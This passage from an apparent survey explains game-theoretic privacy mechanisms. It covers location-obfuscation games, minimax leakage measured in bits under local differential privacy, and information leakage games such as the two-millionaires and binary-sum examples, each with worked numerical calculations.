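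The one-for-one trade-off arises because the service and the attacker both want the true location. When they want different things, the defender can release some information without helping the attacker. In an example from Bell and colleagues, Alice has a coin that is equally likely to be fair or to always land tails, and she tosses it once. Bob wants to know which coin it is, while Eve wants to know how the toss landed. Heads stands for a sensitive medical condition, so Eve loses 10 for missing a heads and 1 for a false alarm.

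With no release, Bob is wrong half the time, and Eve always guesses heads, for an average loss of 0.75. The best mechanism, which is the solution to a linear program, has Alice report every tails truthfully and disguise 30 per cent of heads as tails. A "tails" report then leaves odds of exactly ten to one that the toss was tails, and at those odds Eve's two guesses are equally good. Her average loss is still 0.75, but Bob's error rate falls to 0.325. Eve becomes certain about the heads that Alice reports truthfully, but the payoff doesn't count this because she would have guessed heads anyway.

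### The game on real movements

Shokri and colleagues tested the 2012 game on a month of location traces from 11 randomly chosen people in Lausanne, Switzerland. They divided an area of about 15 by 8 kilometres into 300 regions and built each person's profile from daytime visits to the 30 most popular regions.

They compared the optimal mechanism with a common simple one, which reports a random choice among the true region and its $k-1$ nearest neighbours. For each $k$ from 1 to 30, they measured the simple mechanism's quality loss and capped the optimal mechanism's loss at the same level. They also compared the optimal attack with a Bayesian attack that guesses each region with its posterior probability, ignoring distances. Against a user who disguises only the clinic, the Bayesian attacker would guess "clinic" a quarter of the time after a "home" report. This attacker would be wrong in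 3/8 of those cases, compared with 1/4 for one who always believes the report.

The user had the most privacy when using the optimal mechanism against the Bayesian attack, and the attacker did best when using the optimal attack against the simple mechanism. Neither pairing was an equilibrium, because the losing side could improve by switching to its optimal strategy.

The result was more surprising when the simple mechanism was paired with the Bayesian attack. The user had less privacy than at equilibrium under a tight cap, but more under a looser one. The extra privacy came from the weakness of the attack and would vanish as soon as the attacker adopted a better one.

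The optimal mechanism's advantage was largest when the cap on quality loss was tight. It disappeared when the user set no cap, because even a crude mechanism can then add enough noise to make the report uninformative. Each person's privacy also levelled off at a value that depended on their profile, as it does at 0.4 in the home-or-clinic game.

For one user, the simple mechanism kept false reports close to the true region, while the optimal one spread them over most of the map, including the regions that the user visited often. In that test, every false report counted as the same loss of quality, however far it was from the true region.

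The optimal mechanism was certain to do at least as well as the simple one against the optimal attack, because the researchers computed the mechanism and the attack for the same profile they used to score them. The experiment shows how large the advantage is and at which caps it matters, but not how the mechanism would fare against an attacker who knows more than the profile.

### Many optimal mechanisms, some of them poor

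*Back to the Drawing Board* (Oya, Troncoso and Pérez-González, 2017) critiques the payoff made popular by the 2012 paper, which Troncoso also co-wrote. It proves that the optimal mechanisms for a given cap form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape in which any blend of two optimal mechanisms is also optimal. In the home-or-clinic game, the polytope is a line segment with disguising only home at one end, disguising only the clinic at the other, and the table's "disguise both" row at the midpoint.

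Their main example is the coin mechanism. The user first finds the place $z^*$ that would cause the least quality loss, $Q^*$, if the phone always reported it. For each request, the phone reports the true location with probability $1-Q/Q^*$ and $z^*$ otherwise. In the home-or-clinic game, $z^*$ is home and $Q^*$ is 0.4, so with a cap of $Q=0.2$ the phone reports the true location half the time and "home" otherwise. This is the mechanism that disguises only the clinic.

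The coin mechanism is optimal when the same distance measures the attacker's error and the user's quality loss, but it works poorly in practice. Depending on the coin toss, either the attacker sees the exact location or the service answers a question about the wrong place. A user who keeps retrying after useless answers will eventually send the true location, so the mechanism may hide nothing.

Oya and colleagues trace the problem to averaging, which doesn't limit how little privacy a user gets, or how much quality they lose, in a single use. Measuring privacy and quality loss with different distances does not solve it. If privacy is the attacker's squared error and quality loss is ordinary distance, a user can do very well on average by reporting their true location in most places and the far side of the Earth in a few.

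The same paper shows that optimality in this sense is easy to achieve. Any mechanism can be "remapped" by replacing each output with the place that has the smallest expected distance from the user given that output. The attacker can then do no better than to believe the report, so the attacker's error equals the quality loss. Error can never exceed quality loss when both use the same distance, because the attacker can always believe the report. Any remapped mechanism is therefore optimal for its own level of quality loss.

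The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, makes the problem worse because it returns a corner of the polytope. In the home-or-clinic game, each corner is a mechanism that exposes one of the locations with certainty. Oya and colleagues solved the 2012 program with simplex on a five-by-five grid and found that the solution left the attacker with even less uncertainty than the coin mechanism did.

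One proposal keeps average error and adds other criteria, including conditional entropy, which is the attacker's average remaining uncertainty, in bits, after seeing the report. A mechanism scores well on entropy if it leaves some doubt after every report, and badly if it alternates between complete exposure and complete uncertainty.

To find an optimal mechanism with high entropy, the designer starts with any mechanism and calculates how often each report occurs, then makes each report's probability proportional to that frequency times $e^{-b\,d_q(y,x)}$. The designer repeats these two steps until the probabilities settle. The constant $b$ controls the quality loss, and a final remapping guarantees the optimal average error. With $b = \ln 4$, this procedure solves the home-or-clinic game by disguising home one time in nine and the clinic one time in three, which leaves the attacker 80 per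 cent sure after either report.

The next table compares five mechanisms that all give an average error of 0.2. The attacker starts with 0.97 bits of uncertainty.

| False reports from home | False reports from the clinic | Uncertainty left (bits) | Epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0 | 0.55 | infinite |
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.65 | infinite |
| 1/6 | 1/4 | 0.71 | 1.50 |
| 1/9 | 1/3 | 0.72 | 1.79 |
| 1/5 | 1/5 | 0.70 | 1.39 |

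The mechanism that leaves the most uncertainty does not have the smallest epsilon. Oya and colleagues found the same kind of conflict in tests on check-ins in the San Francisco area, using thousands of places from the location-sharing networks Gowalla and Brightkite. All six mechanisms they compared had the optimal average error after remapping. The iterative mechanism did best on entropy, and the coin mechanism did poorly. Only three of the six provided any guarantee like differential privacy, and on that measure the iterative mechanism did worse than one that added Laplace noise, a standard kind of random error.

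Their other criterion is a limit on the worst quality loss, such as a rule that no report may be more than 1.5 kilometres from the truth. This limit rules out the coin mechanism, but it may also rule out every mechanism with optimal average error. It also conflicts with differential privacy, under which a report that is possible from one place must be possible from every other place, however far away. The custodian in Bon and colleagues' game also uses a worst-case criterion, but for privacy, judging a mechanism by its worst privacy outcome instead of its expected one.

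### Guarantees that do not depend on the profile

The value of the location game is guaranteed only for the profile used to compute it. Suppose the user makes equal numbers of requests in the morning and the afternoon, and is at home for 90 per cent of the morning requests and 30 per cent of the afternoon ones. The overall profile is still 60 per cent home and 40 per cent clinic, but an attacker who also uses the time of each request can get an average error below the game's value of 0.2. Three mechanisms that all give an error of 0.2 against an attacker who knows only the overall profile now give different errors. The error is 0.175 if the user disguises only the clinic, 0.15 if the phone reports the wrong place one time in five from either place, and 0.10 if the user disguises only home.

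Bordenabe, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2014), in *Optimal Geo-Indistinguishable Mechanisms for Location Privacy*, raise this objection and reverse the design. They fix a privacy guarantee that has no prior in it and then minimise the quality loss. The guarantee is geo-indistinguishability, a version of differential privacy for places:

$$C(x,y) \le e^{\varepsilon\, d(x,x')}\,C(x',y) \quad \text{for all } x,x',y.$$

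Two nearby places must produce any given report with similar probabilities, while places far apart can be easier to distinguish. The service may therefore learn that someone is in Paris but not which street they are on. The condition is linear in the mechanism's probabilities, so this problem is also a linear program.

The reversed design also maximises the attacker's error for its level of quality loss, as long as the same distance measures both. If the attacker could reduce the error by reinterpreting the reports, the user could apply the same reinterpretation before sending them. This would preserve the guarantee and lower the quality loss, which is impossible because the design already makes that loss as low as the guarantee allows. The attacker can therefore do no better than take the reports at face value, and the error equals the quality loss. In the home-or-clinic game with the two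 places one unit apart, setting $\varepsilon = \ln 4$ gives the mechanism that reports the wrong place one time in five from either place. Its error and quality loss are both 0.2, and its epsilon stays at 1.39 whatever the attacker knows about the time of day. On two real datasets, Bordenabe and colleagues found that the 2012 mechanism gave the larger error for the profile it was built for, while theirs could do significantly better under other profiles.

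Shokri combined the two approaches in the 2015 version of *Privacy Games*. The program minimises quality loss while requiring both a minimum attacker error and differential privacy, so the game is no longer zero-sum. The error requirement can still be written with linear constraints, because the variables $v_y$ work as before and their sum must now reach a set minimum.

In the home-or-clinic game, requiring only that the attacker's error be at least 0.2 leads to a quality loss of 0.2. If the user also wants the epsilon of the coin-flip survey, $\ln 3$, the phone has to report the wrong place one time in four from either location, which raises both the quality loss and the attacker's error to 0.25. Shokri's tests on ten Lausanne users followed the same pattern. Under the joint mechanism, the attacker's error and the quality loss each equalled the larger of the values under the two separate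 mechanisms. In every test, the larger quality loss was that of differential privacy.

For the same attacker error, the differentially private mechanism in these tests had a much higher quality loss than the mechanism with only an error floor. It did protect somewhat better against a better-informed attacker. When Shokri gave the attacker more evidence about the places each user visited most, such as home and work, the attacker's error fell under every mechanism, but it fell less under the differentially private one.

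Adding the geo-indistinguishability guarantee also makes the program much larger, because it requires a limit for every report and every ordered pair of regions. That means 26,100 limits for 30 regions and about 27 million for 300. Bordenabe and colleagues reduce the growth from cubic to quadratic by imposing limits only along the edges of a sparse network that connects the regions. The limits along a path combine to protect the pair at its ends, but the quality loss is slightly higher.

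A comparison in *Time-Efficient Locally Relevant Geo-Location Privacy Protection* (2024) lists 300 locations for Shokri's joint design. To handle larger maps, *PAnDA* (2025) approximates the optimisation using a set of anchors, and *DISTA-LP* (2026) distributes the linear program. Other researchers avoid the linear program by training neural networks to play attacker and defender.

### Successive reports and other users

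Requests made close together in time can't be treated as independent. In an example from the 2016 paper by Shokri and colleagues, the phone reports a random cell from the three-by-three block around the user, who can move by at most one cell between requests. If the reports are cell (2,2) and then cell (4,4), the second report alone leaves nine possible cells. Given the first report, the user must still be in the bottom-left four-by-four corner of the map, which leaves only four. If the reports are (1,1) and then (4,4), only one path fits: the user was at (2,2) and is now at (3,3). The second report therefore also exposes the first location, which was safe until then.

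The game can handle successive reports if the user replaces the profile with what the attacker already believes. The user updates the attacker's estimate of the previous location with the probabilities of travelling between regions, and uses the result as the prior for the next report. The linear program stays the same, but the user needs a separate solution for each possible previous report, so the phone must store them all or solve a new program between requests. The 2016 paper also adapts the program to protect past and future locations, and the transitions between places. For example, visiting a bank and visiting an official who grants building permits may each be harmless, but going straight from one to the other looks like a bribe.

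Users can also help each other hide their locations. In *Location Privacy Protection Game against Adversary through Multi-user Cooperative Obfuscation*, Hong and Duan (2023) study people who share search results in a common cache, so that one person's query for nearby restaurants can also serve the next person. Each user accepts results within a certain distance of their true location. Users who find suitable results in the cache can report any location. The others must report one within that distance, a worst-case limit like the one that Oya and colleagues recommend. The game between each user and the attacker again becomes a linear program.

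Hong and Duan prove that users get better privacy by sending a blurred query even when the cache already holds what they need. In earlier schemes, users sent nothing in that case, which let the attacker infer that they were somewhere the cache covered. Hong and Duan also replace the linear program with a simple rule for users along a road, who randomly misreport their position in one of two opposite directions. The rule takes the same small amount of computation regardless of the number of locations and guarantees at least three-fifths of the optimal privacy gain. Under the rule, users should blur their location less if they will accept results from farther away.

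## What equilibrium follows when leakage is counted in bits?

The location games fix the user's profile and score the attacker's error. A game can instead measure leakage as mutual information, in bits, and let an opponent choose how common each secret is. *A Privacy-Preserving Game Model for Local Differential Privacy by Using Information-Theoretic Approach* (Wu, Peng and Niu, 2020) presents a game of this kind for local differential privacy, in which each person randomises their own data before sending it, as in the coin-flip survey.

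### Why a saddle point exists

Mutual information already includes the attacker's best inference, because it measures how much an attacker saves in logarithmic loss by stating the posterior. Two things still affect the payoff: the mechanism $C$ and the distribution $P$ of the secret. Suppose the defender chooses $C$ to make the leakage small, and an opponent chooses $P$ to make it large. The payoff, which leaves out any costs the two sides bear, is

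$$I(P,C)=\sum_x P(x)\sum_y C(x,y)\log_2\frac{C(x,y)}{Q(y)},\qquad Q(y)=\sum_x P(x)\,C(x,y),$$

where $Q(y)$ is the overall frequency of report $y$.

The minimax theorem requires this payoff to be convex in $C$. If the defender flips a coin to choose between two mechanisms and the attacker sees the result, the leakage is the average of the two mechanisms' leakages. Hiding the result cannot help the attacker, so the blended mechanism leaks at most that average, as convexity requires.

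The payoff must also be concave in $P$. If a coin decides which of two populations a person comes from, an attacker who sees the coin gains the average of the two leakages. For an attacker who doesn't see it, the report also carries information about which population the person comes from, so the mixed population leaks at least that average.

The opponent can choose any distribution over a finite list of secrets. These distributions form a convex, compact set, as do the mechanisms that satisfy linear limits on accuracy, so the minimax theorem applies and the game has a saddle point. For a fixed mechanism, the most that any distribution can leak is the channel's capacity, which is the highest rate at which the channel can carry messages reliably. The defender wants the lowest capacity that still leaves the reports useful.

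The accuracy limit must not depend on the opponent's choice of $P$. If the defender only had to keep the average error low under $P$, the opponent could change which mechanisms were allowed by changing $P$. Capping the error separately for each value of the secret avoids this.

### The yes/no game

Suppose the secret is yes or no, and the mechanism may misreport each value with probability at most 1/3. At the saddle point, the defender misreports each value with probability 1/3, and the opponent makes "yes" and "no" equally likely.

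To check the opponent's side, let $s$ be the share of people whose true answer is "yes". The share of "yes" reports is then $(1+s)/3$, and the leakage is

$$h\!\left(\tfrac{1+s}{3}\right)-h\!\left(\tfrac13\right),\qquad h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The function $h$ is the binary entropy, which peaks at 1 bit when $p=1/2$. The opponent's best choice is therefore $s=1/2$, and the value of the game is $1-h(1/3)$, or 0.082 bits. If the true answer is "yes" for only one person in ten, the same mechanism leaks 0.030 bits.

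Suppose the defender's mechanism misreports "no" with probability $a$ and "yes" with probability $b$. When the two answers are equally common, swapping $a$ and $b$ doesn't change the leakage. An equal blend of the original and swapped mechanisms misreports both values with probability $(a+b)/2$ and, by convexity, leaks no more than either. The defender can therefore consider only symmetric mechanisms. One that misreports with probability $r$ leaks $1-h(r)$ bits, which falls as $r$ rises towards 1/2, so the defender sets $r$ to its cap of 1/3.

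The defender would choose the symmetric mechanism whatever the distribution, because adding noise to any other allowed mechanism can produce it, and noise added later cannot increase leakage. For example, suppose a mechanism always reports "no" truthfully and misreports "yes" one time in three. If the defender then changes a third of its "no" reports to "yes" and a sixth of its "yes" reports to "no", the result is the symmetric mechanism.

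### Taking turns

Alternating optimisation finds a saddle point by improving one player's strategy while holding the other's fixed:

1. Start with any allowed mechanism.
2. Hold the mechanism fixed and find the distribution that leaks most.
3. Hold that distribution fixed and find the allowed mechanism that leaks least.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the leakage stops changing.

The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, a standard method for computing channel capacity, carries out step 2. It computes the overall frequency of each report, then measures how far each secret's reports diverge from those frequencies. If the divergence for secret $x$ is $D_x$ bits, the algorithm multiplies $P(x)$ by $2^{D_x}$ and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This raises the probability of secrets with distinctive reports. When the probabilities converge, every secret with positive probability has the same divergence,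 which equals the capacity. Step 3 is a convex minimisation with linear constraints, which standard software can solve.

The defender in the yes/no game never has a reason to change strategy, so showing the method at work requires a looser cap. Suppose only the simple average of the two misreporting rates must be at most 1/3. The saddle point is the same, since the symmetry argument depends only on the average. If the defender starts by reporting every "no" truthfully and misreporting two-thirds of "yes" answers, the moves are as follows.

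| Player | Best reply | Leakage (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | 38.7% of true answers are "yes" | 0.1993 |
| Defender | Misreport 34.5% of "no" and 32.1% of "yes" | 0.0776 |
| Opponent | 50.1% of true answers are "yes" | 0.0818 |
| Defender | Misreport 33.3% of each | 0.0817 |

The rows also show how close the process is to the value of the game. After the opponent's move, the leakage is the most that the current mechanism can leak, so it is an upper bound on the value. After the defender's move, it is the least that any allowed mechanism leaks under the current distribution, so it is a lower bound. The first two moves place the value between 0.0776 and 0.1993 bits, and the next two between 0.0817 and 0.0818 bits.

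A saddle point can exist without this procedure finding it. In the truth-or-lie game, players who alternate between pure best replies cycle forever. Here the replies converge because neither depends much on the other. When the opponent moves the share of "yes" answers from 38.7 to 50.1 per cent, the defender's rates change by only about one percentage point.

Some games that are not zero-sum have a firmer guarantee of reaching equilibrium. *Mutual Information as Privacy-Loss Measure in Strategic Communication* (2015) proves that players who take turns adjusting their strategies reach an approximate equilibrium in a game where every move lowers one shared quantity that cannot fall below zero. Leakage cannot be that quantity in a zero-sum game, because the attacker tries to raise it while the defender tries to lower it.

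### When the secret is one record among many

The argument for concavity applies when the report depends on the secret alone, but a statistic computed from a whole dataset also depends on other people's records. Suppose a dataset holds two yes/no answers, and the defender publishes whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even. If the second answer is always "no", or always "yes", the result reveals the first answer completely, which leaks 1 bit when the first answer is equally likely to be either. But if the second answer is equally likely to be "yes" or "no" regardless of the first, the result reveals nothing about the first. Mixing two distributions that each leak 1 bit can therefore produce one that leaks nothing, so the payoff is not concave.

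Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study this larger game in *Computing Maximal Per-Record Leakage and Leakage-Distortion Functions for Privacy Mechanisms*. The opponent chooses a joint distribution for all the records to maximise the leakage about any one of them. An entropy floor requires the opponent's uncertainty about the dataset to be at least a set number of bits. The defender must keep the released answer accurate under a separate distribution that the opponent doesn't control. Wu, Zhang and colleagues prove that leakage is convex in the mechanism, concave in the distribution of the target record, and convex in the conditional distribution of the other records given the target.

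An opponent who maximises a convex function may face several separate peaks, and an algorithm can stop at a low one. Wu, Zhang and colleagues therefore prove only that their alternating method reaches a stationary point, where small changes no longer help either player. The problem appears in their experiments on datasets of four to six yes/no records. The computed leakage sometimes rises with the entropy floor, although the true worst-case leakage cannot, because a higher floor leaves the opponent fewer options. The researchers recommend running the algorithm from several random starting points.

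### Two mechanisms with the same epsilon

The mechanism at the saddle point of the yes/no game has an epsilon of ln 2, or 0.69, because a true report is twice as likely as a false one. *GDP vs. LDP* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2022) gives the general formula for a symmetric yes/no mechanism, $\varepsilon=\ln\frac{1-D}{D}$, where $D$ is the misreporting rate. Other mechanisms with the same epsilon leak different amounts. The table compares four mechanisms when "yes" and "no" are equally common.

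| Mechanism | Misreports "no" | Misreports "yes" | Leakage (bits) | Epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saddle point | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.082 | 0.69 |
| Lopsided | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.049 | 0.69 |
| Saddle point, but half the reports withheld at random | 1/3 of those sent | 1/3 of those sent | 0.041 | 0.69 |
| Symmetric, with more noise | 3/8 | 3/8 | 0.046 | 0.51 |

The lopsided mechanism adds one step to the saddle-point mechanism, in which the defender changes a quarter of the "no" reports to "yes". This reduces leakage by about 40 per cent but makes the reports less accurate. The average misreporting rate is 3/8, and the rate for "no" answers exceeds the cap of 1/3. The symmetric mechanism with the same average rate leaks slightly less and has a smaller epsilon, so it makes better use of the extra noise.

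Withholding reports at random lowers the average leakage without changing epsilon, because epsilon does not depend on how often a report occurs. Liu and colleagues conclude that mutual information falls as epsilon falls. This is true when a defender adds noise to a symmetric mechanism, but it cannot be used to compare mechanisms of different kinds.

A limit on epsilon does cap the leakage in bits. Liu and colleagues report that researchers who used mutual information as a measure of usefulness, and maximised it under a limit on epsilon, arrived at randomised response, the method behind the coin-flip survey. For a yes/no secret and an epsilon of ln 2, the maximum is 0.082 bits, which is what the saddle-point mechanism leaks. That mechanism therefore leaks the least among those that meet the accuracy cap and the most among those that meet the epsilon limit.

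Treating mutual information and epsilon as the same scale can make a mechanism look better than it is. Wu, Zhang and colleagues compare a mechanism that randomly flips a yes/no result with the Laplace and exponential mechanisms, two standard methods in differential privacy. They set each standard mechanism's epsilon equal to the flipping mechanism's worst-case mutual information, and find that flipping distorts the answer less. But the flipping mechanism at the saddle point leaks 0.057 nats and has an epsilon of 0.69, so the comparison holds the standard mechanisms to an epsilon limit twelve times stricter. At least part of flipping's advantage comes from this mismatch.

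### Can an opponent choose the distribution?

An attacker usually cannot choose how many people have an embarrassing secret, but the defender can still use the game to prepare for an unknown distribution. In *Privacy Aware Learning* (Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright, 2012), the data owners choose the mechanism, and a mechanism guarantees a given level of privacy only if its leakage stays within that level for every possible distribution. The paper calls the opponent an adversary in one place and "nature" in another. If the opponent is nature, 0.082 bits is the most the mechanism can leak, whatever the share of true "yes" answers in the population.

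Duchi and colleagues also use a different accuracy requirement. A learner whom the owners don't trust receives disguised numbers that must stay within a fixed range and equal the true numbers on average. Suppose each person's number is −1 or 1, and reports can range from −3 to 3. At the saddle point, people report 3 or −3 and give the correct sign two times in three. Someone whose number is 1 then reports 3 × 2/3 − 3 × 1/3 = 1 on average. This is the mechanism from the yes/no game with new labels, and the value is again 0.082 bits. When the signs are evenly split, the reports have three times the standard deviation of the true numbers, so the learner needs about nine times as many people for the same accuracy. More generally, a limit of $I^*$ on the leakage makes $n$ observations with $d$ coordinates worth roughly $nI^*/d$ undisguised ones.

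Duchi and colleagues also define an optimal mechanism under differential privacy. Among the mechanisms that meet the accuracy requirement with the smallest possible epsilon, it is the one with the lowest worst-case mutual information.

Preparing for the worst distribution adds little leakage in the yes/no game. Under the looser cap on average misreporting, a defender who knew that 20 per cent of true answers were "yes" could design a mechanism that leaked 0.0524 bits. The saddle-point mechanism leaks 0.0527 bits in that population.

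The opponent can also actually choose the distribution. An attacker who writes the survey question could come close to the worst distribution by asking something that about half the respondents would answer "yes" to, such as whether they earn more than the median income.

However, the prior distribution that maximizes leakage is not that of the best-informed attacker. An attacker who already knows that only one person in ten has a true "yes" gets fewer bits from the report than one who starts with even odds, but guesses right more often.

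### When the worst case threatens the data user

The same minimax reasoning can protect the person who uses the data. *Universally Optimal Privacy Mechanisms for Minimax Agents* (Gupte and Sundararajan, 2010) considers a published count, such as the number of adults in San Diego who caught flu in October. The mechanism must satisfy differential privacy at a fixed epsilon, which limits what attackers can learn. The remaining player is a consumer who wants an accurate count and prepares for the true count that would make the expected loss largest. The consumer is therefore Bob rather than Eve, and the opponent is again nature.

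Each consumer has a loss function that never decreases as the answer moves further from the truth. Consumers may also already know something about the count. For example, a drug company knows that the count is at least the number of patients who bought its flu medicine. Consumers can reinterpret the published number in any way, including at random.

If the designer knew a consumer's loss function and side information, a linear program would find the best mechanism for that consumer. Gupte and Sundararajan prove that this isn't necessary. The designer can publish the count with geometric noise, which shifts it by $z$ with probability

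$$\frac{1-\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,\alpha^{|z|},\qquad \alpha=e^{-\varepsilon}.$$

Every consumer who reinterprets this number optimally does as well as they would with a mechanism designed for them.

In their example, the true count is between 0 and 3, $\alpha$ is 1/4, and the consumer's loss is the size of the error. The designer moves any published number outside the range to the nearer end. A consumer who takes the result at face value has an expected error of 0.26 when the true count is 0 or 3, and 0.45 when it is 1 or 2. The best reinterpretation changes a published 0 to 1 and a published 3 to 2, each with probability 2/11. This raises the expected error at the ends of the range and lowers it in the middle, so it is about 0.405 whatever the true count. A Bayesian consumer, who has a prior and minimises average loss, never needs to reinterpret the number at random.

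Reinterpretation also lets the designer publish the same count at several levels of privacy. The designer adds noise to the true count for the first group of consumers, then adds more noise to that result for the next group. If the groups compare their numbers, they learn no more about the database than the group with the least noise already knew. If the designer instead added independent noise to the true count for each group, the groups could average some of it away.

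These results apply to a single count query, and *Impossibility of Differentially Private Universally Optimal Mechanisms* (2010) shows that they don't extend to every kind of query.

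## Why does hiding a random choice, or the order of moves, change the outcome?

An attacker can often act on a system as well as read its output. Someone who wants a password can type a guess and time the rejection, and someone who wants to trace messages through a network can join it. Alvim and colleagues proposed information leakage games in 2017 to model cases in which both players act on the system. The defender chooses an action $d$, such as which of several programs to run, and the attacker chooses an action $a$, such as what to type in. The two actions determine the channel $C_{da}$ from the secret to the output. The attacker sees the output and makes the best guess about the secret, so the payoff is the channel's posterior vulnerability.

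### Information does not average like money

If a hidden fair coin decides which of two chests a lottery winner receives, one holding 100 gold coins and the other 200, the prize is worth 150 coins on average, whether or not the winner learns how the coin fell. Alvim and colleagues contrast this with two oracles, one that always tells the truth and one that always lies. Either oracle can settle whether Alice is single, as long as the questioner knows which one is answering. But if a go-between flips a hidden fair coin to decide which oracle to ask, the answer reveals nothing, because it is equally likely to be true or false.

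Ordinary game theory scores a mixed strategy by averaging the scores of its parts. That rule depends on the independence axiom of von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, under which a player who prefers one option to another should still prefer it after the same third option is mixed into both. Attackers can violate this axiom. In the coin-flip survey, an attacker prefers a respondent who always tells the truth to one who does so three times in four. If a hidden fair coin replaces each respondent half the time with someone who always lies, the first mixture gives true answers half the time, so the attacker learns nothing. The second gives true answers 3/8 of the time, so an attacker who reverses every answer is right 5/8 of the time. The attacker now prefers the second mixture, even though it contains the less truthful respondent.

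For a defender who runs one program with probability $p$ and another with probability $1-p$, and hides which one ran, the attacker's success rate is

$$\sum_y \max_x \pi(x)\big[p\,C(x,y)+(1-p)\,C'(x,y)\big] \;\le\; p\,V[\pi,C]+(1-p)\,V[\pi,C'].$$

The attacker on the left must choose one guess for each output without knowing which program produced it, while the attacker on the right knows which program ran and can choose a separate guess for each program. The two sides are equal when one guess is best for both programs, and the left side is smaller when the best guesses differ. The same argument works for any gain function.

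The payoff is therefore convex in the defender's hidden mixture, as leakage in bits was. It is linear in the attacker's mixture because attackers know their own actions and average over them. These two properties guarantee an equilibrium by the minimax theorem.

### The two-millionaires game

Andrew Yao's millionaires' problem, from 1982, asks how two rich people can find out which of them is richer without revealing their fortunes. In the version by Alvim and colleagues, Don is the defender, and his fortune $x$ is the secret. A trusted server called Jeeves privately asks Alex, the attacker, for her fortune, $a$. Jeeves compares it with Don's and sends him the result. Alex can intercept that result, and she can report any figure she likes. Both numbers are either 0 or 1, and Alex initially considers both values of $x$ equally likely.

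Don can ask Jeeves to run Program 0, which checks whether his fortune $x$ is at most Alex's report $a$, or Program 1, which checks whether $x \ge a$. If Alex reports 0, Program 0 reveals Don's fortune and Program 1 always returns "true". If she reports 1, Program 1 reveals his fortune and Program 0 always returns "true". Her chances of guessing his fortune correctly are as follows.

| | Alex reports 0 | Alex reports 1 |
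|---|---|---|
| Don runs Program 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Don runs Program 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

If Don runs Program 0 with probability $p$, Alex succeeds with probability $(1+p)/2$ when she reports 0 and $(2-p)/2$ when she reports 1. Don minimises the larger of these by choosing $p=1/2$, which makes both 3/4. Alex must also randomise, because if she always reported 0, Don would always run Program 1 and she would learn nothing. According to the 2017 paper, this was the first proof in the study of information flow that an attacker's best strategy sometimes has to be random.

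Don gains from randomising here only because Alex has to choose her report without knowing which program he will run. Once Alex has reported, hiding which program ran does not help him. Suppose she reports 0. The answer "false" can come only from Program 0, and it means that Don has 1. After "true", 0 is the right guess if Program 0 ran and as good as any other guess if Program 1 ran. Alex would therefore make the same guesses if she knew the program.

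### The binary-sum game

In the second game, Jeeves compares two bits. Program 0 returns 0 if $x$ and $a$ are equal and 1 if they differ, and Program 1 returns the opposite. Alex knows her own bit, so if she also knows the program, she can always work out Don's bit, and all four entries in the payoff table are 1. If the payoff of a mixture were the average of its parts' payoffs, nothing Don did would change the payoff.

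With a hidden choice, Alex's success rate is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$, whatever she reports. At $p=1/2$ it falls to 1/2, the same as a blind guess. Don loses no accuracy, because he knows which program he chose and can still interpret the result. In the coin-flip survey, by contrast, the researcher does not see the coin flips, so the noise makes the results less accurate. Alvim and colleagues point out that Don would be in the researcher's position if Jeeves flipped the coin inside a single program and didn't tell him how it landed.

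The truth-or-lie game also had a value of 1/2, but its payoff was linear because the attacker's guess was one of the moves in the table. In a leakage game, the payoff is calculated using the attacker's best guess. If we treated Alex's two ways of reading the output as separate moves, the binary-sum game would become the truth-or-lie game.

### Finding the defender's mixture

For larger games, Alvim and colleagues compute the defender's strategy numerically. Write $\delta$ for the defender's mixture. Against a fixed $\delta$, some single action is a best reply for the attacker, so the defender needs to minimise

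$$f(\delta)=\max_a V\Big[\pi,\ \sum_d \delta(d)\,C_{da}\Big].$$

This function is convex, but it has kinks where the attacker's best action or guess changes, so methods that need a smooth function do not apply. The algorithm instead uses a subgradient, which serves as a slope even at a kink.

1. Start with the uniform mixture.
2. Find the attacker's best action $a^*$ against the current mixture and the best guess $x^*_y$ after each output.
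3. For each defender action, compute the slope $h_d=\sum_y \pi(x^*_y)\,C_{da^*}(x^*_y,y)$. This is how often that attack, with those guesses, would succeed if the defender always played $d$.
4. At step $k$, subtract $s_k=0.1/\sqrt{k}$ times the slopes from the mixture, then replace the result with the nearest set of probabilities that sum to one.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the stopping rule applies.

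The steps shrink over time so that the mixture settles instead of swinging around the optimum.

A third game comes from *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Information-Flow Control via Protocol Composition* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2018). Program 0 multiplies the secret bit by the attacker's bit. Program 1 returns the opposite of the secret bit, except that when the attacker's bit is 1 it returns the secret bit itself one time in three. If the defender runs Program 0 with probability $p$, the attacker succeeds with probability $1-p/2$ by sending 0 and, when $p$ is at least 1/4, with probability $1/3+2p/3$ by sending 1. The two probabilities are equal at $p=4/7$, so the value of the game is 5/7, or about 0.714.

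| Step | Probability of Program 0 | Attacker's best bit | Attacker's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.525 | 0 | 0.738 |
| 3 | 0.543 | 0 | 0.729 |
| 4 | 0.557 | 0 | 0.721 |
| 5 | 0.570 | 0 | 0.715 |
| 6 | 0.581 | 1 | 0.721 |
| 7 | 0.567 | 0 | 0.716 |

At step 6 the mixture has passed the optimum, so the attacker switches to sending 1 and the next step moves it back. Since the success rate can rise between steps, the algorithm should keep the best mixture found so far.

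The stopping rule needs to know how close the result is to the unknown optimum. Each step changes the squared distance between the current mixture and the optimal one by at most $s_i^2\lVert h_i\rVert^2 - 2s_i(f(\delta_i)-f^*)$, where $f^*$ is the value of the game. That squared distance starts at no more than $(n-1)/n$ for a defender with $n$ actions, and it can never be negative. Adding up the steps gives a lower bound on $f^*$:

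$$\ell_k=\frac{2\sum_{i\le k} s_i f(\delta_i)-\frac{n-1}{n}-\sum_{i\le k}s_i^2\lVert h_i\rVert^2}{2\sum_{i\le k}s_i}.$$

(The 2022 paper prints the number of secrets in place of $n$, but the distance is between mixtures of the defender's actions.) The algorithm stops when $f(\delta_k)-\ell_k$ is within a chosen tolerance. This rule can make the algorithm run much longer than necessary. In the third game, the mixture is within 0.001 of the value after four updates, but the rule would take roughly 20,000 steps to certify that it is within 0.01.

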